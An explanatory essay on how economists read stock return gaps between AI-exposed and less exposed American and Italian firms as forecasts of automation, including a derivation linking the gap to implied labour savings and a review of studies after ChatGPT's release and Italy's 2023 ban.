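# What stock return gaps between AI-exposed and less exposed firms say about expected automation

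## What the return gap measures and how share prices carry forecasts

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, compared American companies whose employees did a lot of work that ChatGPT could speed up with companies whose employees did little of it. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, shares in the first group outperformed shares in the second by almost 5%. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the labour costs that the first group could expect to save.

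The difference is an example of an AI-exposure return spread (the spread, for short), which is the return of the stocks most exposed to AI minus the return of the least exposed over a stated period. Economists use such spreads to estimate how fast and how far investors expect AI to take over work. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) gives the usual reason for consulting prices, which is that investors risk money on their convictions while most forecasters do not. A spread is evidence about what investors expect, and they can still be wrong. Inferring their expectations from it takes several steps.

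### Share prices as present values

A share gives its owner a claim on part of a company's future profits. A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar today, because a buyer could put today's dollar to work in the meantime, so investors discount each future payment by the return they require. If the payments grow at a constant rate for ever, the whole discounted series adds up to a short formula, known as the Gordon growth model. The textbook chapter OpenStax's *11.2 Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)* sets it out:

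V = D / (r − g)

Here V is the price of the share, D is the payment that shareholders expect over the next year, r is the yearly return they require, and g is the yearly growth rate of the payments. The formula works only if r is larger than g. A share with an expected payment of $4, a required return of 8% and growth of 3% has a price of $4 divided by 0.05, or $80.

No real company grows at one rate forever, and many pay no dividend. OpenStax gives Amazon as an example and treats this as a major limitation of the method. For such companies, D is better read as the profit that owners could take out, now or later. The simple formula is still good enough to show how much of a share's value comes from distant payments. In the example, payments due more than ten years from now account for about $50 of the $80. Analysts call this part the terminal value, and it matters for automation because much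 of the expected saving may also be distant.

The formula also shows that the cause of a price change is hard to identify from the price alone. Suppose the $80 share rises by 5%, to $84. Investors may have raised next year's expected payment from $4 to $4.20 without changing expected growth. They may instead have raised expected growth from 3% to about 3.24% a year, or lowered the return they require from 8% to about 7.76% without changing their view of the company's profits. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. A share price depends on both forecast payments and the rate at which investors discount them, and a price change alone is not enough to separate the two.

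### Why expected events leave prices alone

Since the price already contains the forecast, it moves when the forecast changes. Suppose new software, if it works, will make the $80 share worth $100. If nobody had thought of the software before its launch, the share jumps by 25% once investors see it work. If investors had already put the odds of success at 90%, the share stood at $98 the day before and rises by only 2%. If they had been certain, it does not move. The software saves the company the same amount of money in each case.

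A price change on the day of an event therefore measures the surprise in the event, so some well-known dates in the history of AI are poorly suited to measurement. Eisfeldt and Schubert, summarising their research, note that the gap between exposed and unexposed firms widened further with the release of GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT's first model, in March 2023. But the exposed firms seem to have made much of that gain early in the month, before the release on March 14. Eisfeldt and colleagues declined to repeat their event study for GPT-4, reasoning that investors already knew the model existed and were waiting only to learn its exact abilities and release date. Anyone who measured from release day would have found a smaller effect and might have wrongly concluded that investors thought little of GPT-4.

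The window needs to be long enough for investors to work out which companies gain, but short enough to limit the effect of unrelated news. Eisfeldt and colleagues used ChatGPT's release date and the ten trading days after it, guided by how long people kept discussing ChatGPT on Twitter. They got similar results with windows of one week and three weeks.

### Revaluation and average return

Shareholders also earn money when nothing surprising happens, and this second source of return is easy to confuse with the first. Turning the formula around, as UBC (2020), a finance lesson from the University of British Columbia, does, gives

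r = D / V + g

The required return equals the payment as a share of the price, plus growth. If no forecast about the $80 share changes, the owner collects $4 over the year and ends it with a share worth $82.40, an 8% gain that reflects no news.

Investors might require a 10% return on a riskier share with the same expected payment and growth. Its price would be about $57, and its owner would earn 10% a year. Its return would exceed the first share's by two percentage points every year, even though nobody had revised a forecast about either company. The extra return that investors require for holding a risk they dislike is called a risk premium.

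A revaluation is a one-time price change caused by changed forecasts. An average return is what a holder earns over many weeks or years, and it can persist while forecasts stay the same. The two can have opposite signs. If investors decided that the $80 share was as risky as the other one, its price would immediately drop by 29%, and its average return would then be higher than before.

The length of the period makes it possible to tell them apart in practice. A risk premium of two percentage points a year amounts to less than a tenth of a percentage point over two weeks, so it can explain little of a 5% gap that opens in that time. Most of such a gap has to come from new opinions about profits or risk. Andrews and Farboodi derive formally that, over a short window, the change in an asset's price is approximately the change in investors' expectation of its discounted payoff, because the ordinary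 return earned in between is negligible.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found that the most exposed American stocks earned 60.4 basis points (0.604 percentage points) a week more than the least exposed between March 2024 and March 2026. That is about 31% a year without compounding. The gap was 34.3 basis points a week when they excluded the weeks in which leading developers released new models. The total gap over the two years can't all be treated as a revaluation, because some of it may be a risk premium. Some may also come from a long run of good surprises, which can arrive in ordinary weeks as well as release weeks. Borri and colleagues allow for both explanations. An average return is evidence about changed forecasts only after someone has shown how much of it investors had required all along.

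### How researchers build the spread

Both studies use a long-short portfolio, which buys one group of stocks and sells another short. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them, which makes a profit if their price falls.

The researcher gives every company an exposure score, ranks the companies from lowest to highest, and divides the ranking into five groups called quintiles. Within each quintile, companies usually count in proportion to their stock market value. The portfolio holds, for example, $100 of the top quintile and a $100 short position in the bottom quintile. If the top quintile rises by 3% and the bottom one falls by 2%, the portfolio earns $5, a spread of 5 percentage points.

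Suppose a banking scare on the same day takes a further 10% off every share. The top quintile is now down 7% and the bottom one down 12%, but the spread is still 5%, because subtraction removes the common component, the part of a price change that is the same for all firms. This is the method's main advantage for a researcher who wants to keep interest rates and election results out of the measurement. However, subtraction also removes the effect of good news about AI if that news raises all share prices equally.

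Eisfeldt and colleagues ranked companies once, on the day before ChatGPT appeared, and followed the same groups afterwards. Their portfolio gained 0.44% a day after adjusting for overall market movements, which over 11 trading days comes to the almost 5% reported above. The average score, weighted by company value, was 44.5% in the top quintile and 26.1% in the bottom one. The return gap therefore compares companies with more exposed work to companies with less, and even the less exposed ones had a good deal of work that AI could speed up.

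Borri and colleagues re-rank companies every week into quintiles of about 680 stocks, and companies frequently move in and out of the top group. That group's cumulative gain is therefore the return from a trading rule that updates the portfolio each week, rather than the increase in value of a fixed set of companies.

### Three kinds of exposure

Exposure means how strongly AI affects a firm's costs, sales or share price, and researchers measure it in different ways. Task exposure is the share of the work of a firm's employees that AI could do or speed up. Product exposure is how much a firm sells AI, sells things that AI developers need, such as chips, or builds AI into its products. Researchers estimate co-movement exposure from the past behaviour of a firm's share price. The main example is the AI beta, which measures how strongly a stock's return moves with weekly growth in AI use, after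 allowing for the market's return.

To measure task exposure, Eisfeldt and colleagues had a language model score 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, a database of American occupations. A task got one point if ChatGPT would at least halve the time it takes, half a point if that would need additional software, and otherwise nothing. They averaged the scores within each occupation, then weighted the occupations by their share of a firm's workforce. Among the largest companies, IBM scored near the top, and Walmart, Target and Starbucks near the bottom.

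Borri and colleagues estimate each stock's AI beta by comparing its returns over the preceding 13 weeks with weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than four hundred language models. On this measure, the industry with the most positive exposure is retail, which includes Walmart and Target. Existing task-based scores explain less than 2% of the differences between occupations in their measure. Two studies can therefore both report a return gap based on AI exposure while sorting companies in almost unrelated ways, so a figure from one cannot simply confirm or refute a figure from the other.

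A high task score also doesn't show whether AI will help or hurt a company. A firm that pays many people to write code may save on wages, or it may lose customers who no longer need it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), an early attempt to infer forecasts of advanced AI from financial prices, predicted that companies would lose value if AI could replace them, especially if their value lay in a well-trained workforce. In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, companies with exposed workforces gained. Investors at that point apparently gave more weight to cheaper labour than to the replacement of whole businesses, but the spread is the net result of the two expectations, so both could be large.

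### Speed, extent and transformative AI

A forecast of automation has at least two parts, extent and speed. Extent is the share of labour cost that automation is expected to save in the end. Speed, written λ in the formula that converts a spread into a forecast, is how quickly the expected saving arrives. If a company spends $100 million a year on wages and its investors expect AI eventually to save $30 million of that, the extent is 30%, whether the saving takes three years to arrive or thirty. The share price depends on both extent and speed, since investors discount late savings more heavily than early ones.

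Transformative AI is AI that changes growth and work at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that did much to popularize the term, says most people who encounter the definition underestimate how large a change it describes. The foundation means a change far larger than what business writers call a fourth industrial revolution, with a greater effect on human welfare than the Black Death or the two world wars. Andrews and Farboodi use the term for AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, including a catastrophic one. A 5% return gap between two groups of companies could arise from a much smaller change than either definition requires. For example, a technology that cut office costs by a tenth over twenty years would be worth a lot to shareholders but would be far from transformative.

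Economists and investors disagree about what these return gaps imply. Some think the gaps are small and conclude that investors expect AI to automate little work or to take a long time doing it. Others take large, repeated price changes among exposed companies as a sign that investors expect a lot of automation soon. Still others argue that the gaps cannot show which view is right, because they omit effects AI has on all companies alike and gains that go to workers and customers instead of shareholders.

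## How to turn a return gap into an automation forecast

A short formula links the gap in value between two groups of companies to the labour cost that investors expect AI to save, and it shows where these views differ. The derivation needs only the present-value reasoning behind the Gordon growth model and an assumption about how savings build up over time.

### Deriving the formula

Two hypothetical companies are alike except for the work their employees do. Each has yearly revenue R, spends a share s of it on labour and keeps a share m as profit. Revenue, wages and profit all grow at rate g, and investors require a return r. Before investors expect any effect from AI, each company is worth mR/k, where k = r − g. If revenue is $100, s is 0.30, m is 0.12 and k is 0.04, each company pays $30 in wages, earns $12 in profit and is worth $300.

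Suppose AI can do or speed up work that accounts for 45% of labour cost at the first company and 20% at the second. The gap between these shares, here 0.25, is e. Let c be the fraction of exposed labour cost that AI saves in the end, so that the extent of automation at either company is its exposed share multiplied by c. Once AI has had its full effect, the first company saves e·s·c·R more each year than the second. Some of that money may go to workers as higher pay, to customers as lower prices, or to suppliers. The part that stays with shareholders is the retained share, φ. As a fraction of the original profit, mR, the shareholders' extra gain is

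φ · (e·s·c/m)

If the whole saving arrived immediately, the gap in value would also be 7%, because a permanent 7% rise in profit raises the present value of profit by 7%. But companies need time to buy software and reorganise work. A simple assumption is that after t years a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the final saving is in place, which rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Half of the final saving is in place after about seven years if the speed λ is 0.10, and after about 35 years if it is 0.02.

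The present value of the shareholders' extra gain is the sum of all the future savings they keep, each growing with the company and discounted back to today:

∫₀^∞ φ·e·s·c·R · exp(gt) · [1 − exp(−λt)] · exp(−rt) dt

The growth and discount terms combine into exp(−kt). That leaves the constant φ·e·s·c·R multiplied by

∫₀^∞ [exp(−kt) − exp(−(k + λ)t)] dt = 1/k − 1/(k + λ) = λ / [k(k + λ)]

Here 1/k is what the saving would be worth if all of it started today, and 1/(k + λ) is the loss from having to wait. Dividing by the company's original value, mR/k, removes R and one k:

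**gap in value = φ · (e·s·c/m) · λ/(k + λ)**

The last factor is the fraction of the saving's value that remains after discounting for the delay. With k at 0.04, this fraction is 71% when λ is 0.10 and 33% when λ is 0.02.

The same factor applies if the saving comes all at once on an unknown date. If the chance of arrival is a constant λ per year, the probability that the saving has arrived by year t is 1 − exp(−λt), so the expected saving in each year is the same as under a gradual rollout. A λ of 0.10 can therefore describe either a gradual rollout that has already begun or a sudden change that investors expect in ten years on average. Both give the same share price as long as investors want no extra return for the uncertainty.

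### A worked example

Suppose a researcher observes a gap of 5%, close to what Eisfeldt and colleagues found after ChatGPT's release. Let e be 0.25, s 0.30, m 0.12 and k 0.04, as in the two companies above. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates from company accounts. The retained share, the speed and the saving remain unknown, and choosing the first two determines the third.

| Retained share (φ) | Speed (λ) | Time until half the saving is in place | Implied saving on exposed labour cost (c) |
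|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 7 years | 11% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 35 years | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 7 years | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 7 years | 112% (impossible) |

The top row is easy to check in dollars. The first company has $7.50 more exposed labour cost than the second. Saving 11.2% of that saves $0.84 a year, which would be worth $21 if the savings started today. The delay reduces the $21 to $15, which is 5% of the company's $300 value.

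With these inputs, the researcher can infer from the 5% gap only that φ, c and the delay factor multiply to 0.08. One investor may think AI will save a ninth of exposed labour cost and shareholders will keep all of the saving. Another may think AI will save more than half and shareholders will keep a fifth. Their forecasts of automation differ by a factor of five, yet both would pay the same price for the shares. The first investor expects the more exposed company to save about 5% of its total labour cost, and the second expects 25%.

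The gap rules out some beliefs, because a company cannot save more than it spends. Even if the whole saving arrived immediately, shareholders would have to keep at least 8% of it to justify a 5% gap. The minimum rises to 11% at a λ of 0.10 and 24% at a λ of 0.02. Someone who is confident that shareholders keep only a fifth of the saving can therefore reject a λ of 0.02, which would require a saving of 120% of exposed labour cost. On its own, the gap excludes hardly any speeds. If AI eventually saved all exposed labour cost and shareholders kept everything, half of the saving could take two centuries to arrive and the gap would still be 5%.

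The implied saving is also an average over the outcomes investors think are possible, so a small figure is compatible with a serious possibility of extensive automation. Investors would arrive at 11% if they were sure of an 11% saving, but also if they saw a one-in-five chance of a 56% saving and otherwise expected none.

### How the inputs affect the answer

The exposure scores researchers use were not designed for this formula. In the ChatGPT study, full exposure meant halving the time a task takes, and Schubert (2025) specifies in slides on the measure that quality must stay equal. If companies saved exactly half the time on every exposed task and turned all of it into lower labour costs, c would be 50%. The 11% in the table is far below that, and the 56% is slightly above it.

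Investors who trust the technology may still expect a saving well below 50%, because time saved on one task may reappear as work on another. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. An investor who foresaw this would choose a c well below the time saved on writing code.

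Schubert's firm scores are also based on headcount rather than pay. They use the number of employees in each occupation, taken from LinkedIn profiles, while e in the formula is a gap in shares of labour cost. If the exposed 40% of a company's staff earn 60% of its wages, the headcount score understates the cost that AI could affect. The implied saving also depends on the size of the score gap. In the ChatGPT study, the average scores of the top and bottom groups were only 18.4 points apart. Using 0.184 instead of 0.25 for e raises the implied saving in the top row from 11% to 15%.

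The most fragile assumption may be that both companies have the same labour share and profit margin. A given wage saving raises profit by a larger percentage at a company with a thin margin. Suppose the exposed company is a software firm with a labour share of 0.30 and a margin of 0.20, and the less exposed one is a retailer with a labour share of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05. Exposed labour cost is still 45% of total labour cost at the software firm and 20% at the retailer, but it is nearly the same as a multiple of profit, at 0.675 and 0.60. A saving of 11% would now open a gap of only 0.6%, and a 5% gap would require a saving of 93%. These numbers are hypothetical too, but some large retailers did score near the bottom in the ChatGPT study, and retailing is typically a low-margin business. Converting a spread into an automation forecast therefore requires the labour costs and margins of the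 actual companies.

The formula also uses the same c, λ and φ for every company. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that the effect of workforce exposure was stronger at firms with more data assets. Investors may have expected these firms to save more on the same work, to do so sooner, or to keep more of the gain, any of which would widen the return gap.

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy are also sensitive to their inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula to forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, but they reach very different conclusions because they use different inputs. A forecast converted from share prices has the advantage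 that the observed return gap limits which inputs can be combined, though the table shows how widely they can still vary.

### What the formula omits

The formula attributes the entire gap to savings on existing work. Other factors can also move share prices when investors hear news about AI, and omitting them makes the implied saving too high in some cases and too low in others.

**New demand.** A company with lower costs can cut prices and sell more, or use AI to offer products it couldn't offer before. If 2 points of the 5% gap come from expected extra sales, the implied saving in the top row falls from 11% to 7%. If investors instead expect exposed companies to lose customers, the expected savings must offset those losses and still account for the observed gap.

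New demand also weakens the link between a company's gain and its employment. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025) that AI strongly substitutes for labour in individual tasks but has only modest effects on overall employment. Demand for workers falls in exposed occupations, but firms that adopt AI become more productive and want more labour. Workers also lose less when AI affects only a few of their tasks, because they can shift effort to the others. Shareholders might therefore gain 5% from AI at a company whose wage bill barely changes, and the formula would wrongly treat that gain as a saving on labour.

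A tax that takes the same share of old profits and new savings cancels out of the formula. But if the researcher calculates the margin m from after-tax profit and counts the savings before tax, the implied saving will be too low. At a tax rate of 21%, correcting this raises it from 11% to 14%. Investors may also expect governments to tax the gains from automation more heavily than other profits, which would lower the value of a given saving.

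Companies pay adjustment costs, such as software, training and reorganisation, before they see most of the benefit. If the present value of these costs is higher in the exposed group by 3% of company value, the savings have to be worth 8% to leave a gap of 5%, and the implied c rises to 18%. The price of AI is also uncertain. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) notes that smaller firms may come to rely on AI infrastructure owned by a few very large companies. The market power of those companies could affect the price of AI services and slow their adoption. Higher prices would reduce φ, because suppliers would take more of the gain, and slower adoption would reduce λ.

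**Entry by rivals.** The formula holds the retained share constant forever, which is generous to shareholders. Competitors can buy the same AI tools, and new companies can enter the market without the old wage bill. Suppose shareholders at first keep every dollar saved, but competition erodes the share they keep by 10% a year. With δ for the rate of erosion, the delay factor λ/(k + λ) becomes

k·λ / [(k + δ)(k + δ + λ)]

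With k at 0.04 and both λ and δ at 0.10, this is 0.12, compared with 0.71 when shareholders keep the gain permanently. Using 0.12 instead of 0.71 raises the implied saving from 11% to 67%. How long companies keep their gains can therefore matter as much as how much AI saves, and the evidence on how long they keep them comes from sources other than the return gap.

**Changes in the discount rate.** The derivation assumes that news about AI does not change k. If the news makes the exposed companies seem riskier, k rises and their value falls. Even an increase in k from 4% to 4.1% lowers a company's value by 2.4%. If only the exposed group is affected, an observed gap of 5% then reflects a gain from savings of about 7.6%, partly offset by the higher k, and the implied c is 17%. There is some reason to expect such an increase. Borri and colleagues cite research by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson,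 who found that companies investing more in AI have higher market betas, meaning that their shares move more strongly with the market. Investors normally require a higher return on such shares.

**Earlier expectations.** The savings in the table are in addition to what investors already expected. If investors thought before ChatGPT's release that AI would save 10% of exposed labour cost, the top row of the table implies that they afterwards expected 21%. Investors may also have come to expect the same amount of automation sooner. Suppose that before the release they expected an eventual saving of 30%, with a λ of 0.02 and all of it going to shareholders. That would already have added about 6% to the value of the exposed company relative to the other. If they then raised λ to 0.06, bringing the halfway date forward from 35 years to 12, and left the 30% unchanged, the relative value would rise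 by about another 5%.

A researcher who knew the sizes of these omitted effects could correct for them. Without that information, reporting a range of savings is better than reporting a single figure.

### A conversion for software engineering

In *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026) use share prices to estimate the effect of AI on software engineering. According to Borri and colleagues' summary, they measure the exposure of firms' stock returns to an index of AI shares, then infer the gains in software engineering productivity that the market expects. Like the AI beta, this exposure measures co-movement, but with the prices of AI companies instead of the growth in AI use.

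The two kinds of co-movement are not interchangeable. When Borri and colleagues re-estimated their AI betas controlling for the returns on a basket of AI and robotics funds, the most exposed stocks still outperformed the least exposed by 53.1 basis points a week, compared with 60.4 before. An index of AI shares can also rise because investors expect higher profits at chip makers or AI developers, even if they have not changed their minds about savings at the companies that use AI. Inferring productivity from such an index requires separating these possibilities.

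A productivity gain also differs from the saving c, although converting between them is easy when output stays the same. If programmers become 25% more productive, the company needs 20% fewer hours of their work for the same software. The 11% saving in the table corresponds to a productivity gain of about 13%, and the 56% saving to about 127%.

Researchers can compare investors' expectations for software with what AI tools already do, but the result depends on which stage of development they measure. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the large gains from AI coding tools shrink between writing code and releasing software. It estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. If AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, companies therefore increase their use of AI relative to human work by only about 2.5%, because they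 still need people for the remaining steps. Across four major app marketplaces, the paper found a moderate increase in the number of new apps and no increase in total usage. Extra code benefits shareholders only if it makes development cheaper or leads to software that customers use. A productivity gain inferred from share prices is therefore more comparable to the gain in finished software than to the much larger gain in code written.

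## The case that small gaps show markets expect limited automation

Most companies pay far more in wages than they earn in profit, so even a modest saving on labour can raise profit a lot. Fortune (2026) reported in September that American profits had reached a record 14.9% of GDP, while labour's share had fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since the government began counting in 1947. Labour still received about three and a half times as much as profit, so cutting labour costs by a tenth would raise profit by about 35% if shareholders kept all the savings.

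Companies also differ in how much of their work AI could do, so a large saving should help some of them much more than others. An investor who expected this before others did could buy the exposed companies' stocks, sell the others short, and collect the difference in returns once prices adjusted. Professional investors make their living from such trades, so if many of them expected AI to take over a large part of office work within a few years, exposed companies' stocks should have returned far more than the others. The gap that opened after ChatGPT's release was about 5%. By this argument, investors expected AI to automate only a little work, or to take a long time doing it.

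### How wide the gap should be

The conversion formula gives an idea of what "far ahead" means. Take the two hypothetical companies from the worked example, whose exposed shares of labour cost differ by 25 percentage points. Suppose AI eventually saves 80% of exposed labour cost and shareholders keep all of the saving. Let λ be 0.20, which puts half of the saving in place after about three and a half years. Then

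gap in value = 1 × (0.25 × 0.30 × 0.80 / 0.12) × 0.20/(0.04 + 0.20) ≈ 42%

The more exposed company saves $6 a year more than the other. That extra saving would be worth $150 if all of it began today, but the delay reduces its value to $125, or about 42 percent of the company's initial $300 value. The observed gap is about an eighth as large.

Less dramatic forecasts also imply gaps well above 5%. The last column below uses 18.4 points instead of the 25-point difference, because 18.4 is the difference in average scores between the top and bottom groups in the ChatGPT study.

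| Final saving on exposed labour cost | Time until half is in place | Gap with a 25-point difference | Gap with an 18.4-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 years | 42% | 31% |
| 80% | 35 years | 17% | 12% |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 26% | 19% |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 5% | 4% |

The third row is probably the most useful for the argument because it requires no forecast of better AI. It assumes only that companies turn the time savings behind the study's exposure scores into lower labour costs. If investors had expected companies to do this within a few years and keep the proceeds, the gap should have been 19% to 26%. Schubert made a similar calculation for the economy in a talk transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026). Multiplying each occupation's wage bill by its exposed share of tasks and by 50% gives potential labour value of around $1 trillion a year from the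 AI of 2023, an estimate Schubert called very rough. A 5% gap suggests that investors either expected companies to realise only a fraction of this potential or expected the value to go to someone other than shareholders.

The bottom row, where the two companies save 4.5% and 2% of their total labour cost, is closer to mainstream forecasts of job losses than the top row, where they save 36% and 16%. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected AI eventually to displace 6% to 7% of workers, or roughly 11 million jobs. Labour savings are not the same as displaced workers, because a company can save hours without dismissing anyone, but the observed gap is still much easier to reconcile with Goldman's forecast than with the benchmark.

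The benchmark assumes that shareholders keep the entire saving. If they kept only an eighth of it, the gap in the top row would also be about 5%.

The argument also depends on the two companies having the same profit margin. For the hypothetical software firm and retailer introduced earlier, with margins of 20% and 5%, the 80% saving would raise the software firm's value by 45% and the retailer's by 40%. A researcher would see the same 5-point gap if investors expected very little automation. The argument assumes thin margins, but they narrow the gap when the less exposed companies have the thinnest ones. The argument therefore needs a comparison between similar companies, which the ChatGPT study partly supplies.

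### The gap after ChatGPT's release

Eisfeldt and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to score the tasks, and research assistants checked a sample of the scores. By these scores, 14% of tasks were directly exposed, such as writing supporting code for web applications, and another 22% were exposed only with additional software, such as reviewing a restaurant's financial transactions. Connecting heating equipment scored zero. Average exposure was 40% for white-collar occupations and 9% for blue-collar and service occupations.

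Differences in exposure shrank considerably when the researchers combined occupations into companies. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, exposure ranged from 0% to 53% across occupations, but only from 27% to 44% across the 2,518 listed companies in the study. Even a company that mostly employs drivers or shop assistants needs accountants and managers. The premise that exposure differs widely between firms is therefore only partly right, and the 31% in the last column of the table is a fairer benchmark for this study than 42%.

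The daily return gap between the most and least exposed groups is 0.44% after allowing for overall market movements, or about 5% over the 11 trading days. Also allowing for company size, valuation, profitability and investment reduces it to 0.35% a day, or just under 4% in total. The gap is unlikely to be chance, since the 0.44% is 4.7 times its standard error and the researchers found no significant differences in the periods immediately before and after. A 5% gap is large for two weeks on the stock market, but small compared with what rapid, extensive automation would be worth.

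The daily gap has barely changed between versions of the paper. In the first, from May 2023, Eisfeldt and colleagues reported a gap of more than 0.4% a day, and a total of over 9% by the end of March 2023. Their interpretation changed more: at first they took no position on whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive, but in the newest version, which uses profit data up to the third quarter of 2024, they conclude that replacement explains most of the gain in value.

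The researchers also sorted companies into thirds within each industry. Labour costs and margins usually differ less within an industry than between software and retailing, so this removes some of the distortion in the benchmark. The return gaps within industries were about as large as those from sorting all companies together. Separate regressions that controlled for labour intensity and return on assets gave similar results. If investors had expected very large savings but unequal margins had hidden them, the gap should have been noticeably wider among similar companies.

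The within-industry sort also helps to separate savings on labour from sales of AI products. As a further check, Eisfeldt and colleagues left out the information and professional services sectors and found a gap of 0.38% a day, compared with 0.35% for all companies on the same adjustment. They also controlled for four measures of product exposure, including AI keywords in annual reports and a Goldman Sachs list of companies likely to benefit from AI in the near term. A company one standard deviation (about 8 points) more exposed than another gained an extra 1.7% during the two weeks without these controls and 1.4% with them. With the benchmark's inputs, the same difference in exposure would produce an extra gain of about 13%.

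The researchers suggest that the effect was stronger at companies with more data because a company's own data helps it use AI and is hard for new competitors to copy. If so, investors may have thought that ChatGPT could do a lot of work but that only some companies were ready to use it. The small average gap would then reflect their view of companies as much as their view of the technology.

Analysts' forecasts moved by more than share prices did. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, analysts raised their forecasts of 2023 earnings per share by about 2.6% for each standard deviation of exposure, and they also raised their forecasts of long-term growth. Eisfeldt and colleagues calculate that these revisions would justify a 6.7% increase in a company's value, about four times the 1.7% increase in its share price. The two figures reflect different news, because analysts had until May 2023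 and could take GPT-4 into account. The calculation is also sensitive to how long companies sustain the higher growth. Even the 6.7% figure is only about half of the 13% benchmark.

Actual profits also rose with exposure. By the third quarter of 2024, an extra standard deviation of exposure was associated with a 0.13 percentage point rise in gross profitability (revenue minus the cost of goods sold, as a share of assets). Revenue did not change significantly, which suggests that the improvement came from lower costs.

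A company with one standard deviation more exposure to AI cut its job postings for the most exposed third of occupations by 11% relative to other companies, in data that end in August 2023. Its employment in those occupations fell by only 0.6%. The cut in postings was more than twice as large where AI could do a job's core tasks (for a proofreader, correcting errors) as where it could do only supplemental tasks (for an architect, preparing maintenance manuals). The share price response was also about 75% stronger where the exposure came entirely from core tasks.

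Given these results, the small gap looks like a reasonable forecast for the first year or two. Investors favoured the companies that later reduced hiring and improved profits, and the changes were modest. According to the Atlanta Fed transcript, Schubert still described the employment effects in most research as relatively small in May 2026, though their size may partly reflect companies that are still experimenting.

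### What two weeks in 2022 leave out

An obvious objection is that the 5% gap measures how much ChatGPT changed investors' expectations, not how much automation they expect. The benchmark compares investors who expect no saving with investors who expect an 80% saving, but nobody has observed investors make that shift. Suppose investors think that either the benchmark saving will happen or none will. A 5% gap then means that they raised the probability of the saving by 12 percentage points. The probability could have risen from 2% to 14% or from 60% to 72%. The two-week gap would be the same in both cases, but in the second, investors would expect a great deal of automation.

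ChatGPT was also only one product, and investors impressed by it might still have doubted that much better models would soon follow. In the talk transcribed by the Atlanta Fed, Schubert said that new generations of AI should bring further revaluations until investors come to anticipate them. He also said that AI agents, which can carry out long chains of tasks, had improved greatly since November 2025, and warned that estimates of AI's productivity potential go out of date almost immediately. We can therefore infer little from the 5% gap about what investors expect in 2026.

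The argument can be restated to meet this objection. If investors came to expect rapid and extensive automation at any point after 2022, the exposed companies should have made the missing gains then. The gap had reached 9% by the end of March 2023, so the first two weeks understated the change, but 9% is still far below 31% or 42%. Extending the measurement to 2026 brings in more unrelated news, such as changes in oil prices and interest rates. Later events are useful evidence because they show whether investors valued AI more highly once they had seen more of it.

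### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy until April 28. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used the ban as a natural experiment, since regulators had given no warning and acted for privacy reasons unrelated to company profits.

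The researchers used the industry scores from the ChatGPT study to classify information companies and professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed. They left out finance because of that spring's banking troubles. Italian companies in the exposed industries lost 1.5% relative to the others within three days and 5.48% over the whole ban.

To check whether investors were turning against AI companies across Europe, Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 Italian companies with 228 from the rest of the European Union and the United Kingdom by industry, market value and return on assets. They then compared the gap in returns between exposed and less exposed companies in Italy with the same gap elsewhere. The Italian gap was 8.7 percentage points lower. Exposed companies in the other countries outperformed less exposed ones by 4.7% over the same period, so the estimates imply that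 exposed Italian companies trailed less exposed Italian ones by about 4%.

These losses are too large to be the cost of a month without ChatGPT. In the benchmark, the more exposed company eventually saves $6 a year more than the other. Losing that full saving for a month would cost it 50 cents, less than 0.2% of its $300 value. Most observers also expected OpenAI to return. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after its return, and suggest that the ban may have damaged confidence in the long-run prospects of exposed companies in Italy.

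If investors feared a lasting loss of access, they must have valued that access highly. If the ban convinced them that Italian companies had a one-in-four chance of losing generative AI permanently, a 5.5% fall would imply that the technology was worth 22% of the exposed companies' value relative to the others, well into the benchmark table's range. With a one-in-two chance, it would be worth 11%. Either figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors expected little automation.

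The Italian evidence is weaker than the American evidence. The exposed group consists of two industries in one country, and some of the companies in it sell AI products. One of them, the language software company Expert.AI, fell by about 8% on the day of the announcement. Other news about a few large companies could also move the result over four weeks. But the researchers showed that exposed industries had not underperformed after Moody's, a credit rating agency, lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022, so general sensitivity to bad Italian news is unlikely to explain the result. Their results were similar when they used only British companies for comparison, which matters because France, Spain and Germany had opened their own investigations.

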